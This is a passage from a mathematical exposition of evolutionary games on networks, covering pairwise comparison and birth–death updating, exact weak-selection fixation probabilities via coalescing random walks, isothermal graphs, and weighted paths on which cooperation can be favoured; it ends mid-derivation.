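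Update rules can also differ in whether strategies coexist. Ohtsuki and Nowak describe a Rock–Scissors–Paper game in which a well-mixed population oscillates more and more widely until two of the three strategies are lost. On a regular network with k = 3, the same happens under birth–death updating, while death–birth and imitation updating lead to stable coexistence.

### Pairwise comparison

Another common rule compares the payoffs of two neighbours directly:

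1. Pick a random individual j and a random neighbour i.
2. Let j adopt i's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ(u_i − u_j))).

Ohtsuki and Nowak find that pairwise comparison leads to the same replicator equation as birth–death updating. This follows from what happens on a single edge. For small δ, the adoption probability is 1/2 + δ(u_i − u_j)/4. The probability that i's strategy replaces j's in one step, minus the probability of the reverse, is therefore

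- pairwise comparison: δ(u_i − u_j)/(2kN)
- birth–death: δ(u_i − u_j)/(kN).

Without selection, copying across an edge is also half as frequent under pairwise comparison as under birth–death updating. Pairwise comparison is therefore birth–death updating at half the speed, with the same fixation probabilities to first order in δ. The argument applies to each edge separately, so it holds without pair approximation for any game on any regular network.

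Pairwise comparison and birth–death updating are equivalent under weak selection only when all nodes have the same degree. Pairwise comparison picks the individual that may change before it picks the one to copy. Without selection, it is a voter model at half speed, whereas birth–death updating is the invasion process. These two processes give very different fixation probabilities on a star. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, describe the rules as equivalent under weak selection without restricting the claim to regular networks, which makes it too general.

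The equivalence also depends on weak selection. With exponential fitness, the odds that i replaces j rather than the reverse are exp(δ(u_i − u_j)) under both rules, even if δ is large. But copying occurs at the same total rate across every edge under pairwise comparison, whereas under birth–death updating the rate is proportional to F_i + F_j, so it is higher between fitter individuals. The fixation probabilities are still equal at any selection strength on the complete graph, and on a cycle that starts with a single mutant, because at any moment all edges between a mutant and a resident have the same pair of fitness values.

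### Where pair approximation is inexact

Pair approximation is exact on an infinite tree in which every node has k neighbours. A tree has no loops, so individuals two steps apart can influence each other only through the node between them. Finite regular networks always have loops. Short loops become rare on random regular networks as the population grows, but remain common on lattices.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect by simulating neutral evolution on networks with an average of four neighbours per node. The predicted number of mixed edges was clearly inaccurate in small populations and on networks with unequal degrees. Hauert and Miękisz simulated the Snowdrift game on a lattice of 10,000 individuals and found systematic deviations from pair approximation. They attributed these partly to the lattice and partly to selection that was not infinitely weak, and found smaller deviations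 on random regular networks. For games with more than two players under death–birth updating, Peña, Wu and colleagues (*Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, 2016) confirmed their approximations on random regular networks and cycles but found systematic differences on other networks.

For the donation game, however, the thresholds are exact in the limit of a large population, even on networks with loops. In a finite population they are higher. Under death–birth updating, cooperation needs

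b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k),

provided N is greater than 2k. With 100 individuals, the threshold is 4.26 instead of 4 for k = 4, and 12.25 instead of 10 for k = 10. The exact threshold for imitation, which Allen and Nowak derive, is 6.56 instead of 6 for 100 individuals with four neighbours each.

### The exact result for any starting arrangement

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, removed the need for an approximation and for a random starting position. Suppose n cooperators start anywhere on a regular network, and let M be the number of edges between cooperators and defectors. With averaged payoffs, their result for birth–death updating is that cooperators take over with probability

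n/N − (δ/2)[bM/(kN) + cn(N − n)/N],

to first order in δ. Both terms in the brackets are positive whenever both types are present. Weak selection therefore lowers cooperators' chances from every mixed arrangement, and a larger benefit lowers them further.

The effect of the benefit has a short proof. To first order, one can follow the neutral process and add up the small push from selection at each step. The benefit's share of the push depends on how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperators on mixed edges have than the defectors. Let d_i be the number of i's neighbours that have the other type. A cooperator at i has k − d_i cooperating neighbours and is on d_i mixed edges. A defector at j has d_j cooperating neighbours and is on d_j mixed edges. Over all mixed edges, the cooperators' lead is therefore

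Σ_C d_i(k − d_i) − Σ_D d_j² = kM − Σ_i d_i²,

where the first sum covers the cooperators, the second the defectors and the last all nodes.

The same expression describes how M changes. Without selection, node i changes type with probability d_i/(kN) per step. Its d_i mixed edges then stop being mixed, and its other k − d_i edges become mixed. The expected change in M is

Σ_i d_i(k − 2d_i)/(kN) = 2(kM − Σ_i d_i²)/(kN).

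Cooperators on mixed edges thus get more help than the defectors only while the number of mixed edges is rising on average. No mixed edges are left once one type has taken over, so the expected changes in their number add up to −M over the whole process. In total, the benefit changes the fixation probability by −δbM/(2kN), however strongly the cooperators cluster.

For a single cooperator, M = k, and the formula becomes

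ρ_C ≈ 1/N − δ[(N − 1)c + b]/(2N).

Under weak selection, a single cooperator has the same chance of fixation on every regular network as on the complete graph, regardless of the degree k or where the cooperator starts. A mutant with constant fitness r = 1 − δ(c + b/(N − 1)) also has this chance of fixation.

Other starting arrangements need a different r. The biased invasion process matches the game to first order if

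r = 1 − δ[c + bM/(kn(N − n))],

which depends on the number of mixed edges. The next table shows this for the Frucht graph, a network of 12 nodes with three neighbours each and no symmetry, which Chen and colleagues use as an example. Here b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01. The last column gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs under death–birth updating, from another formula in the same paper.

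| Starting cooperators | Mixed edges | Neutral probability | Birth–death probability | Matching r | Death–birth threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 0.0833 | 0.0767 | 0.9855 | 5.00 |
| Two neighbours with no common neighbour | 4 | 0.1667 | 0.1556 | 0.9867 | 4.67 |
| Three in a triangle | 3 | 0.2500 | 0.2367 | 0.9881 | 3.90 |
| Three at least three steps apart | 9 | 0.2500 | 0.2325 | 0.9844 | 6.00 |

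The differences in r disappear in large populations. A type with m members has at most km mixed edges, so the benefit's contribution to r is at most 2δb/N, however the types are arranged. In the limit of weak selection, the donation game on a large regular network therefore behaves like an invasion process with r = 1 − δc. This need not hold at a fixed selection strength, as shown by the higher fixation probability of a single defector on a large cycle.

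The exact results also cover other games. If a single mutant starts at any node of a regular network, the condition for weak selection to favour A over B under birth–death updating is the same as on the complete graph and the cycle. In the Snowdrift game in a large population, selection favours cooperation if b/c is above 3/2. Weak selection therefore favours the same strategy on all regular networks, even though the long-lasting mixture of the two strategies can differ between networks. Allen and colleagues later extended the analysis to weighted networks with the same total weight at every node.

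Under death–birth updating, the starting arrangement can determine whether selection helps cooperators. On the Frucht graph with b/c = 4.5, selection raises the chances of three cooperators in a triangle but lowers those of a single cooperator. Starting with more cooperators doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues describe a network of nine nodes with four neighbours each on which selection helps a single cooperator only if b/c is above 28, and doesn't help one arrangement of several cooperators at any b/c. On large networks, the threshold for b/c approaches k for every arrangement. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cancer models, notes that cooperation can also succeed if only some of the steps follow death–birth updating.

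## How does weak selection turn a game into a calculation on the neutral invasion process?

For the donation game on a regular network, the first-order effect of the benefit came from following the neutral process and adding up the small contribution of selection at each step. The same approach works for every two-strategy game on every undirected network, weighted or not. It gives the most general equivalence between games and the invasion process, which is that, to first order in δ, a game's fixation probabilities are averages over the histories of the neutral invasion process.

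Allen, Lippner and colleagues worked this out for arbitrary weighted networks in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016). Their main results concern death–birth updating, and they treat birth–death updating in an appendix. In *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019), McAvoy and Allen extended the method to any starting arrangement and to a broad class of models. Chowdhury reduces the birth–death case to two numbers, K and J, which depend on the network but not on the payoffs.

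### A small drift in a conserved quantity

Let s_i be the total weight of the edges at node i, which is its degree if the network has no weights. Without selection, the weighted share of cooperators,

ω = Σ_i v_i x_i, with v_i = (1/s_i)/Z and Z = Σ_l 1/s_l,

has an expected change of zero in every configuration. A game disturbs this balance. The offspring of i replaces j with probability F_i p_ij / Σ_l F_l, which changes ω by v_j(x_i − x_j). The product p_ij v_j equals γ_ij/Z, where

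γ_ij = w_ij / (s_i s_j)

is the same in both directions. Combining the two directions of copying on each edge gives

E[Δω] = Σ_{i<j} γ_ij (F_i − F_j)(x_i − x_j) / (Z Σ_l F_l).

If all fitness values are equal, this is zero. Under weak selection F_i − F_j is δ(u_i − u_j), so the numerator is already proportional to δ, and replacing the total fitness by N causes only a second-order error:

E[Δω] ≈ δ/(NZ) × Σ_{i<j} γ_ij (u_i − u_j)(x_i − x_j).

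Only edges between a cooperator and a defector contribute. Each adds the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, multiplied by γ_ij. McAvoy and Allen note that payoffs can be random, because only their expected values matter at first order.

In the donation game, let y_i = Σ_k p_ik x_k be the share of i's contacts that are with cooperators. On an edge between a cooperator at i and a defector at j, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is −c + b(y_i − y_j). The cost c always lowers this difference, and the benefit b raises it only if the cooperator has a larger share of its contacts with cooperators than the defector does.

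### Summing the drift over neutral histories

As in the neutral case, the cooperators' fixation probability is the expected final value of ω, which equals its starting value plus its expected changes over all later steps. This is true at any selection strength, but we have to average the changes over the histories of the game itself, which are as hard to find as the fixation probability.

Weak selection removes this difficulty. Each expected change is proportional to δ, and the probabilities of the game's histories differ from neutral ones only by terms of order δ. Using neutral histories therefore causes an error of order δ². This approximation needs a proof because the process can run for any number of steps. Allen and colleagues credit one to Yu-Ting Chen's 2013 work on regular networks.

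Suppose a single cooperator starts at a random node. Let K and J be the expected totals, over all steps of the neutral process, of

- for K: Σ_{i<j} γ_ij (x_i − x_j)²
- for J: Σ_{i<j} γ_ij (x_i − x_j)(y_i − y_j).

K measures how much contact there is between the two types before one of them wins. J measures how far cooperators on mixed edges are ahead of defectors in the share of their contacts that cooperate. The starting value of ω averages 1/N, so

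ρ_C ≈ 1/N + δ(bJ − cK)/(NZ).

The result for a single defector follows by symmetry. Exchanging the two types everywhere turns each payoff u_i into b − c − u_i. This reverses the sign of every payoff difference and of every x_i − x_j, so their product stays the same. Selection therefore changes the cooperators' chance of winning by the same amount as before, and

ρ_D ≈ 1/N − δ(bJ − cK)/(NZ).

Weak selection favours cooperation if

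bJ − cK > 0.

K is always positive, so selection favors cooperation only if J is positive and the benefit-to-cost ratio is above K/J.

K also has a meaning outside games. If mutants have a fixed fitness r close to 1, the same derivation gives a fixation probability of 1/N + (r − 1)K/(NZ). The donation game therefore matches the biased invasion process to first order if

r = 1 − δ(c − bJ/K).

Every network has such an r, but the expression for r contains J/K, which describes how types cluster on that network and depends on where the first cooperator can appear.

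### Tracing pairs of ancestors

K and J are averages over whole configurations, and there are 2^N of these. But both depend only on how often pairs of nodes hold different types. Let D_ij be the expected number of steps during which i and j differ in the neutral process. Then

K = Σ_{i<j} γ_ij D_ij.

For J, one can write x_i x_k as half of x_i + x_k − (x_i − x_k)². The single terms cancel because the contact shares of i and of j both add up to 1, which leaves

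J = ½ Σ_{i<j} γ_ij Σ_k (p_ik − p_jk)(D_jk − D_ik).

J is positive if, over the whole process, individuals agree more with their own contacts than with the contacts of the neighbours they compete with. This is hard to achieve because each individual is itself one of its neighbours' contacts, and it always agrees with itself.

Tracing ancestry backwards in time gives the D_ij. Without selection, types don't affect who replaces whom, so one can choose all the replacements at random first and assign the types afterwards. The individual now at node i inherited its type through a line of ancestors. With each step back in time, a line at i moves to k with probability p_ki/N. Two lines move separately until one reaches the other's node, where they have a common ancestor, and they stay together from then on. Probabilists call such lines coalescing random walks and the time until they meet the coalescence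 time.

After t steps, i and j hold different types only if their lines, traced back to the start, have not met and exactly one of them ends at the original cooperator. For two lines that end at different nodes, this has probability 2/N. So D_ij is 2/N times the mean number of steps until the two lines meet. Considering one step at a time gives the pair equations,

(T_i + T_j) D_ij = 2 + Σ_k (p_ki D_kj + p_kj D_ik) for i ≠ j,

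with D_ii = 0. Here T_i is the temperature of node i, the total rate at which others replace it. The left side accounts for the lines leaving i and j, and the sum on the right for the pairs of nodes they move to.

Each pair of nodes gives one equation, for a total of N(N − 1)/2. A network of 20 nodes therefore needs 190 equations instead of 1,048,574, and one of 100 nodes needs 4,950 instead of about 10^30. The time to solve them by standard methods grows as N⁶, which is manageable for networks of moderate size. For paths and cycles, Chowdhury found a shortcut that takes time proportional to N³.

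The appendix on birth–death updating in the 2016 paper by Allen and colleagues gives these equations with two indices swapped. The swapped equations have no solution even on a path of three nodes. Chowdhury's version and the equations of McAvoy and Allen have the indices in the right places.

When a single cooperator starts at a random node, every node holds a cooperator with probability 1/N at every step of the neutral process. The effect of a game therefore depends entirely on correlations between nodes, which an approximation based on average densities leaves out.

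Other starting arrangements change two terms but not the network or the ancestral walks. In the pair equations, the constant 2 becomes N if exactly one of i and j starts as a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. In the formula for the fixation probability, the starting value of ω replaces 1/N.

### The three-node path and the triangle

The three-node path, solved exactly earlier, is a convenient test. The ends have s_1 = s_3 = 1 and the middle has s_2 = 2, so Z = 5/2 and γ_12 = γ_23 = 1/2. The middle node always receives the offspring of both ends, and each end receives half the offspring of the middle, so the temperatures are T_1 = T_3 = 1/2 and T_2 = 2. By symmetry D_12 = D_23, and the pair equations are

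(5/2) D_12 = 2 + D_13

D_13 = 2 + D_12.

The solution is D_12 = 8/3 and D_13 = 14/3. The two ends differ for longer than neighbours do, because their lines can meet only through the middle.

The two edges contribute equally to K, which is 2 × ½ × 8/3 = 8/3. For J, the sum over k on the edge between 1 and 2 has three terms:

- k = 1: (0 − ½)(D_12 − 0) = −4/3
- k = 2: (1 − 0)(0 − D_12) = −8/3
- k = 3: (0 − ½)(D_23 − D_13) = 1.

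They add up to −3, and both edges together give J = 2 × ½ × ½ × (−3) = −3/2. The predicted difference is therefore

ρ_C − ρ_D ≈ −δ(18b + 32c)/45.

Both the cost and the benefit work against cooperators. The next table compares this prediction with the exact solution for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Selection strength δ | First-order ρ_C − ρ_D | Exact ρ_C − ρ_D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0191 | −0.0189 |
| 0.1 | −0.191 | −0.173 |
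| 0.5 | −0.956 | −0.615 |

The error is about 1% at δ = 0.01 and 10% at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.5 the formula gives ρ_C = −0.14, which is impossible for a probability, although it still correctly predicts which strategy is favored.

The equations also give a separate fixation probability for each starting position. A cooperator that starts in the middle has K = 2 and J = −3/2, and its fixation probability is 0.2 − δ(b/5 + 4c/15). One that starts at an end has K = 3 and J = −3/2, and its probability is 0.4 − δ(b/5 + 2c/5). At δ = 0.01 these formulas give 0.1913 and 0.3900, and the exact values are 0.1915 and 0.3901. No single r matches both positions, because to first order the middle requires r = 1 − δ(c + 3b/4) and the ends require r = 1 − δ(c + b/2).

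Joining the two ends turns the path into a triangle, where every temperature is 1, Z = 3/2 and every γ_ij is 1/4. All pairs are now equivalent, so the pair equations reduce to 2D = 2 + D and every D_ij is 2. Then K = 3/2, J = −3/4 and

bJ − cK = −¾(b + 2c).

The difference ρ_C − ρ_D is about −δ(b + 2c)/3, or −0.0167 with the same payoffs and δ = 0.01. The extra edge weakens selection against cooperation.

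A star with L leaves has only two kinds of pairs, so it has a general solution as well:

K = L(L² − L + 2)/(L + 1) and J = −[(L − 1)² + 2]/2.

On a star, J is negative for every number of leaves. With ten nodes, ρ_C − ρ_D is about −δ(0.72b + 1.46c), compared with −δ(0.1b + 0.9c) on the complete graph of the same size. For b = 3 and c = 1, weak selection acts three times as strongly against cooperators on the star, and most of the difference comes from the benefit term.

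### General two-strategy games

In a general game, with R, S, T and P as before, the payoffs contain products such as x_i y_i, because what an A earns depends on its own type and on its neighbours' types together. On a mixed edge, the payoff lead of an A at i over a B at j is

y_i R + (1 − y_i)S − y_j T − (1 − y_j)P.

Averaging this over the times when i and j differ requires knowing how often they differ while a third node, one of their contacts, holds an A. Calculating ρ_A alone therefore requires triples of nodes as well as pairs. For 100 nodes, the triples add 161,700 unknowns to the 4,950 for pairs. McAvoy and Allen state that, in general, if the first-order effect of payoffs on replacement is a polynomial of degree D in the types, the number of equations grows as N^(D+1). The donation game has degree 1, and most other two-strategy games have degree 2.

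Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B is easier. The neutral histories that start from a single B are those that start from a single A with the types exchanged. Adding the payoff lead on an edge to the lead after the exchange gives

(1 + y_i − y_j)(R − P) + (1 − y_i + y_j)(S − T),

and the terms that involve three nodes cancel. Only K and J remain:

ρ_A − ρ_B ≈ δ/(NZ) × [(K + J)(R − P) + (K − J)(S − T)].

The factor 1 + y_i − y_j is the share of i's contacts that are with its own type plus the same share for j. The factor 1 − y_i + y_j is the corresponding sum for contacts with the opposite type. K + J and K − J are therefore totals of the two kinds of encounters along the boundary between the types. K − J is always positive, because the two individuals on a mixed edge also play each other. Dividing by it turns the criterion for A to be favoured into

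σR + S > T + σP, with σ = (K + J)/(K − J).

The structure coefficient σ is the weight of payoffs against one's own type relative to payoffs against the other type. It is 0.28 on the three-node path and 1/3 on the triangle. It approaches 1/3 on a star as the number of leaves grows, which recovers the condition R + 3S > 3T + P. It approaches 1 on a complete graph as the number of nodes grows.

Researchers are still extending the method to other settings. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses two and three ancestral lines to study games that change over time under death–birth updating. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia, 2026) expands around the neutral solution for Moran processes with more than two types.

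### Isothermal networks

On most networks, finding K and J requires solving the pair equations. On isothermal networks, where all temperatures are equal, K and J depend only on the number of nodes. An undirected network is isothermal when all nodes have the same total weight s_i, which can be set to 1. Then Z = N, all temperatures are 1, and γ_ij = p_ij = p_ji.

K follows from the number of cooperators. Without selection this number is equally likely to rise or fall at each change, and starting from one cooperator it changes N − 1 times on average before one type has won. In any given step it changes with probability (2/N) Σ_{i<j} p_ij (x_i − x_j)², and these probabilities add up to 2K/N over the whole process. So

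K = N(N − 1)/2.

J follows from the pair equations, which on an isothermal network say that

Σ_k (p_ik D_jk + p_jk D_ik) = 2D_ij − 2.

The left side measures how much i and j disagree with each other's contacts. With m_i = Σ_k p_ik D_ik for i's disagreement with its own contacts, J becomes

J = ½ Σ_{i<j} p_ij (2D_ij − 2 − m_i − m_j).

The terms with D_ij add up to 2K. So do the terms with m_i and m_j, because each edge appears once from either end. They cancel, and since all the p_ij together add up to N/2,

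J = −N/2.

The criterion for cooperation is therefore

−(N/2)[(N − 1)c + b] > 0,

which is never true if b and c are positive. For a general game, σ = (N − 2)/N, the same as in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, by Allen and colleagues, contains this result.

It also covers networks that aren't regular, because individuals may have very different numbers of neighbours as long as their total weights are equal. One of their examples is a wheel, with a hub joined to n nodes around a rim. Edges to the hub have weight 1/n and edges along the rim have weight (n − 1)/(2n). With ten nodes on the rim, the hub has ten neighbours and every other node has three. Under weak selection, ρ_C − ρ_D is −δ(b + 10c)/11, the same as on a complete graph of 11 nodes.

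Their own proof uses meeting times. If one of two ancestral lines moves at each step, the lines of an individual and a random contact take N − 1 steps to meet on average. The competitor's contacts are two steps from the individual, and their lines take only N − 2 steps on average, because a two-step walk sometimes returns to its start. The competitor's contacts are thus slightly more likely to share the cooperator's type than the cooperator's own contacts are. This gives the competitor an advantage of b, compared with the total cost of (N − 1)c.

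Allen and colleagues compare their result with the isothermal theorem for fixed fitness. In both cases, the structure of an isothermal network does not matter under birth–death updating. However, the isothermal theorem is exact for every r, while the result for games holds only for weak selection. For games other than the donation game, the result also covers only which strategy is favoured, and the individual values of ρ_A and ρ_B can still differ from one isothermal network to another.

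On other networks, σ varies, even between networks with the same number of nodes. In a game with R = 3.2, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 0, weak selection favours A if 3.2σ is greater than 1 and B if it is less. The value of 3.2σ is 1.07 on the triangle, so weak selection favours A there, but 0.90 on the three-node path, where it favours B. Chowdhury found that J can even be positive on some networks with unequal total weights.

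### Games as perturbations of the voter model

Mathematicians have treated spatial games in a closely related way. In a 2013 monograph, Ted Cox, Richard Durrett and Edwin Perkins studied what they call voter model perturbations, processes whose rates are those of the voter model plus a small extra term. Durrett applied this theory to evolutionary games in 2014. In both approaches, coalescing random walks describe how types cluster without selection, and the payoffs then act on those clusters.

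Cox, Durrett and Perkins work on infinite lattices with at least three dimensions, where there is no fixation probability. They rescale space and time as the perturbation becomes weaker, and the local density of each type then follows a reaction–diffusion equation. For a game, the reaction term is a replicator equation with modified payoffs, and the modification depends on the lattice only through a few probabilities that ancestral lines meet. This replicator equation resembles the one that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived by pair approximation, but it is proved for lattices, which contain loops.

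A birth–death game is a perturbation of the invasion process. On a regular lattice it is also a perturbation of the voter model, because the two processes are the same there. On a network with unequal total weights, their ancestral lines move differently. Under the voter model, a line at i moves to k in proportion to p_ik, the share of i's contacts that involve k. Under the invasion process, it moves in proportion to p_ki, the share of k's contacts that involve i. Using the voter model's meeting times on such a network would therefore give the wrong K and J.

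### Why the method stops at weak selection

The backward calculation works because neutral replacements do not depend on types. When δ is too large to treat as a small correction, an individual's chance of reproducing depends on its own type and its neighbours' types at that moment. We can then no longer draw the replacements first and assign the types later, so the ancestral lines depend on the types.

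The same problem appears in the equations for pairs. In a game, the rate at which i and j come to differ depends on the fitness of their possible parents, which depends on the types of further nodes. The equations for pairs therefore involve triples, and those for triples involve still larger groups. Weak selection ends this chain because the correction already carries a factor of δ, so its value in the neutral process is enough. Without that factor, the chain generally ends only when the equations include whole configurations.

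Computer scientists have reason to think no general shortcut exists. Both papers by Allen and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak. According to the paper on isothermal graphs, determining the outcome of a game on a network is NP-hard when selection is not weak. An algorithm that solved every case in time bounded by a power of N would also solve a large class of problems believed to have no fast solution. The result concerns the general problem, so it does not conflict with the exact solutions for complete graphs, cycles and stars.

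How small δ has to be depends on the network, and no single value is small enough for all of them. Allen and colleagues tested their weak-selection thresholds for death–birth updating by simulating four kinds of networks with 100 nodes each. Cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, about as much as an experiment had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast, and the thresholds were still highly accurate. But Chowdhury points out that if some contacts are much stronger than others, the first-order criterion can be right only for a very small range of δ.

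## Can birth–death updating ever favour cooperation?

Under birth–death updating, weak selection never favours cooperation on an isothermal network. In 2019, Allen and colleagues left open whether it could ever do so on a weighted network that is not isothermal.

The criterion bJ − cK > 0 could already be used to check any particular network. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, checked all 12,111 connected unweighted networks with three to eight nodes. For the donation game with averaged payoffs, none favoured cooperation under birth–death updating at any benefit-to-cost ratio, while nearly half did under death–birth updating. Wang and Su tested whether ρ_C is above 1/N, which for this game is equivalent under weak selection to testing whether ρ_C is above ρ_D.

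Most of these networks have nodes of different degrees and are therefore not isothermal, so unequal total weights alone do not help cooperators. The obstacle also depends on the game. Wang and Su mainly study public goods games, in which cooperators contribute to a common pool, the pool is multiplied by a fixed factor, and every member of the group gets an equal share, so a cooperator gets back part of its contribution. In these games, birth–death updating favours cooperation on all the networks except the complete graphs if the factor is large enough.

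Chowdhury answered the open question in 2026. With suitable weights, birth–death updating can favour cooperation in the donation game too, and on many networks the required benefit-to-cost ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

### Two groups on a six-node path

A path has six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, and its five edges have weights Q, q, 1, q, Q in that order, where q is large and Q is much larger than q. The next table shows where offspring go if q = 100 and Q = 1,000,000. The right half of the path mirrors the left.

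| Parent | Offspring sent outwards | Offspring sent towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | none | 100% to node 2 |
| Node 2 | 99.99% to node 1 | 0.01% to node 3 |
| Node 3 | 99% to node 2 | 1% to node 4 |

The edge between nodes 2 and 3 has the same weight in both directions, but it makes up nearly all of node 3's total weight and almost none of node 2's. Node 3 therefore regularly sends offspring to node 2 but rarely receives any. Without selection, the individual at node 3 reproduces once in 6 steps on average, while a neighbour's offspring replaces it only once in about 600 steps. Nodes 3 and 4 are protected in this way, and the other four nodes are their followers. Since reproductive value is inversely proportional to total weight, the two protected nodes hold 99.98% of it.

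A single cooperator placed at a random node starts at a follower with probability 2/3, and descendants of the nearest protected defector soon replace it. With probability 1/3 it starts at a protected node, where it at first earns −c and the neighbour it helps is a defector with higher fitness. On most networks this is when cooperators do worst, but here the neighbour sends almost all its offspring away from the cooperator, so its advantage hardly matters. The cooperator's offspring take over the adjacent follower, whose offspring then take over the end node.

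The path now holds three cooperators, who earn about b − c each, and three defectors, who earn about nothing. Only an offspring that crosses the middle edge is likely to change this. Both protected nodes send the same small share of their offspring across, 1/(q + 1), so the first to cross is a cooperator with odds of F to 1, where F is the fitness of an individual with payoff b − c. The newcomer's followers usually adopt its type before the next crossing. As the weights move further apart, the fixation probabilities therefore approach

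ρ_C = (1/3) × F/(F + 1) and ρ_D = (1/3) × 1/(F + 1).

Cooperation is favoured in this limit whenever b is greater than c. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.1 and exponential fitness, ρ_C is 0.183 and ρ_D is 0.150. For the same game on a complete graph of six nodes, ρ_C is 0.108 and ρ_D is 0.240.

The biased invasion process on this path has the same limiting probabilities if r = F. The game therefore again behaves like an invasion process, but the matching r is now about 1 + δ(b − c), which is above 1, whereas on isothermal networks it was always below 1.

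The criterion with K and J gives the same result. While both types are present, the middle edge is usually the only one that joins a cooperator to a defector. The cooperator on that edge has nearly all its contacts with cooperators, while the defector has almost none with them. J is then almost as large as K, so the threshold K/J is close to 1. If Q = q³, the threshold is approximately 1 + 6/q for large q. Chowdhury's exact values are 2.32 for q = 10 and 1.06 for q = 100.

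Each group needs three nodes because the protected node must have a neighbour that receives its offspring but sends few of its own back. That neighbour must send the rest to a second follower.

Tight groups without protected nodes are not enough for selection to favour cooperation. Chowdhury considers a complete graph of five nodes split into a pair and a triple, with strong edges inside each group and weak edges between them. The edges within each group have equal weights, as do the edges between the groups. Established individuals interact mostly with their own type, yet weak selection never favours cooperation, however strong the internal edges are. A new cooperator has to displace members of its own group, the individuals it helps most.

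### Larger networks

The same construction works on any path with at least six nodes. One edge with at least three nodes on each side gets weight 1, the edges next to it get weight q, and all others get weight Q. The odds remain F to 1 even if the two groups differ in size, because only the protected nodes send offspring across the weight-1 edge. A randomly placed mutant starts at a protected node with probability 2/N, so ρ_C approaches (2/N) × F/(F + 1). For a given N and Q = q⁴, the threshold is approximately 1 + (N/2 + 3)/q. A threshold of 1.01 requires a q of about 600 on a path of six nodes and about 1,300 on a path of 20.

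Many other networks contain a path through all their nodes. One can choose weights on the path that favour cooperation and give every remaining edge a very small weight. K and J change only slightly, so the network still favours cooperation. Every network with at least six nodes and such a path can therefore have a threshold arbitrarily close to 1.

This includes cycles and complete graphs, which never favour cooperation under weak selection if all their weights are equal. It also includes many of the networks that Wang and Su checked. Equal weights prevented those networks from supporting cooperation, although the same edges could support it with different weights.

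A path through all nodes is sufficient but not necessary, because the mechanism also works on branched networks made of two adjacent protected nodes, each attached to its own connected group of at least two followers.

### Why the benefit must exceed the cost

No choice of weights can lower the threshold to 1 or below. Chowdhury proves this for any selection strength at which fitness stays positive and increases with payoff, using a comparison across single edges.

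Consider a cooperator at i and a defector at j who are neighbours. As before, y_i is the share of i's contacts that are with cooperators. The defector makes up a share p_ij of the cooperator's contacts, so y_i is at most 1 − p_ij. The cooperator makes up a share p_ji of the defector's contacts, so y_j is at least p_ji. Therefore

u_i − u_j = −c + b(y_i − y_j) ≤ −c + b(1 − p_ij − p_ji).

If b is at most c, the right side is negative, and the cooperator is less fit than the defector on every mixed edge.

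At every selection strength, the expected change in ω, the weighted share of cooperators, is a sum of these fitness differences, each multiplied by a positive number. So ω falls on average in every mixed configuration, and the cooperators' fixation probability is below its neutral value. The same argument shows that a single defector does better than a neutral mutant. With uniform placement,

ρ_C < 1/N < ρ_D whenever b ≤ c.

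The inequality also limits how low the threshold can be on a particular network. Suppose that p_ij + p_ji is at least ε on every edge. Cooperators are then less fit on every mixed edge unless b(1 − ε) is at least c, so the threshold cannot be below 1/(1 − ε). A threshold near 1 therefore requires an edge that makes up only a small share of the contacts at both of its ends. On the six-node path with q = 100, the smallest sum is 2/101, on the middle edge, which gives a lower bound of 1.02. The actual threshold is 1.06.

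The argument rules out cooperation on some networks. On a cycle with equal weights, p_ij + p_ji is 1 on every edge, so the benefit can never make up for the cost. The same is true on a star, whatever its weights. A leaf's only contact is the hub, so a cooperating leaf next to a defecting hub gets no benefit, while a defecting leaf next to a cooperating hub gets all of b. In both cases the cooperator earns at least c less than the defector.

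### What smaller networks can achieve

Two complete groups of three need at least six nodes. With at most three nodes, every mixed configuration has only one cooperator or only one defector. A lone cooperator gets no benefit, and a lone defector has only cooperators as contacts, so the benefit always favours defectors. Some networks of four or five nodes favour cooperation, but their thresholds are higher than 1.

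**The four-cycle.** The edges of this cycle have weights 1, q, Q and q, in order, where q is large and Q is much larger than q². The two ends of the edge with weight 1 are protected. The other two nodes are closely linked, and each protected node sends nearly all its offspring to its neighbour in that pair.

Suppose one protected node holds a cooperator and the other a defector. The pair then changes between three arrangements: both cooperate, both defect, or each matches the protected node next to it. Without selection, the rates of change between the mixed arrangement and each of the uniform ones are equal in both directions, so each arrangement occurs a third of the time. The protected cooperator therefore has a cooperating neighbour in the pair two thirds of the time, compared with one third for the protected defector. The cooperator's average payoff is higher by

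(2/3 − 1/3)b − c = b/3 − c,

which is positive if b/c is above 3. Chowdhury proves that no other weights on the four-cycle give a lower threshold.

In the five-cycle with weights 1, q, Q, Q, q, the protected nodes compete over three nodes instead of two. The boundary between cooperators and defectors has four possible positions along this chain. The boundary is next to a given protected node only a sixth of the time, because the node in the middle of the chain splits its offspring between two neighbours. The protected cooperator's neighbour on the chain therefore cooperates 5/6 of the time, and the protected defector's neighbour 1/6 of the time. The difference is 2/3, so the threshold approaches 3/2.

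**The five-node path.** One group has three nodes and the other has two. The edge weights are A, 1, q, Q, with Q ≫ A ≫ q ≫ 1. Nodes 1 and 2 then form an unprotected pair, and node 3 is protected by its followers at nodes 4 and 5. A cooperator that enters a pair of defectors has to beat the partner it helps. It earns −c and the partner earns b, so under weak selection its odds of taking over the pair are 1 − δ(b + c) to 1.

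Let p be the corresponding probability and let η = q/A, which is small. Offspring from the pair reach node 3 about η times as often as offspring from node 3 reach the pair. There are two ways for cooperation to start:

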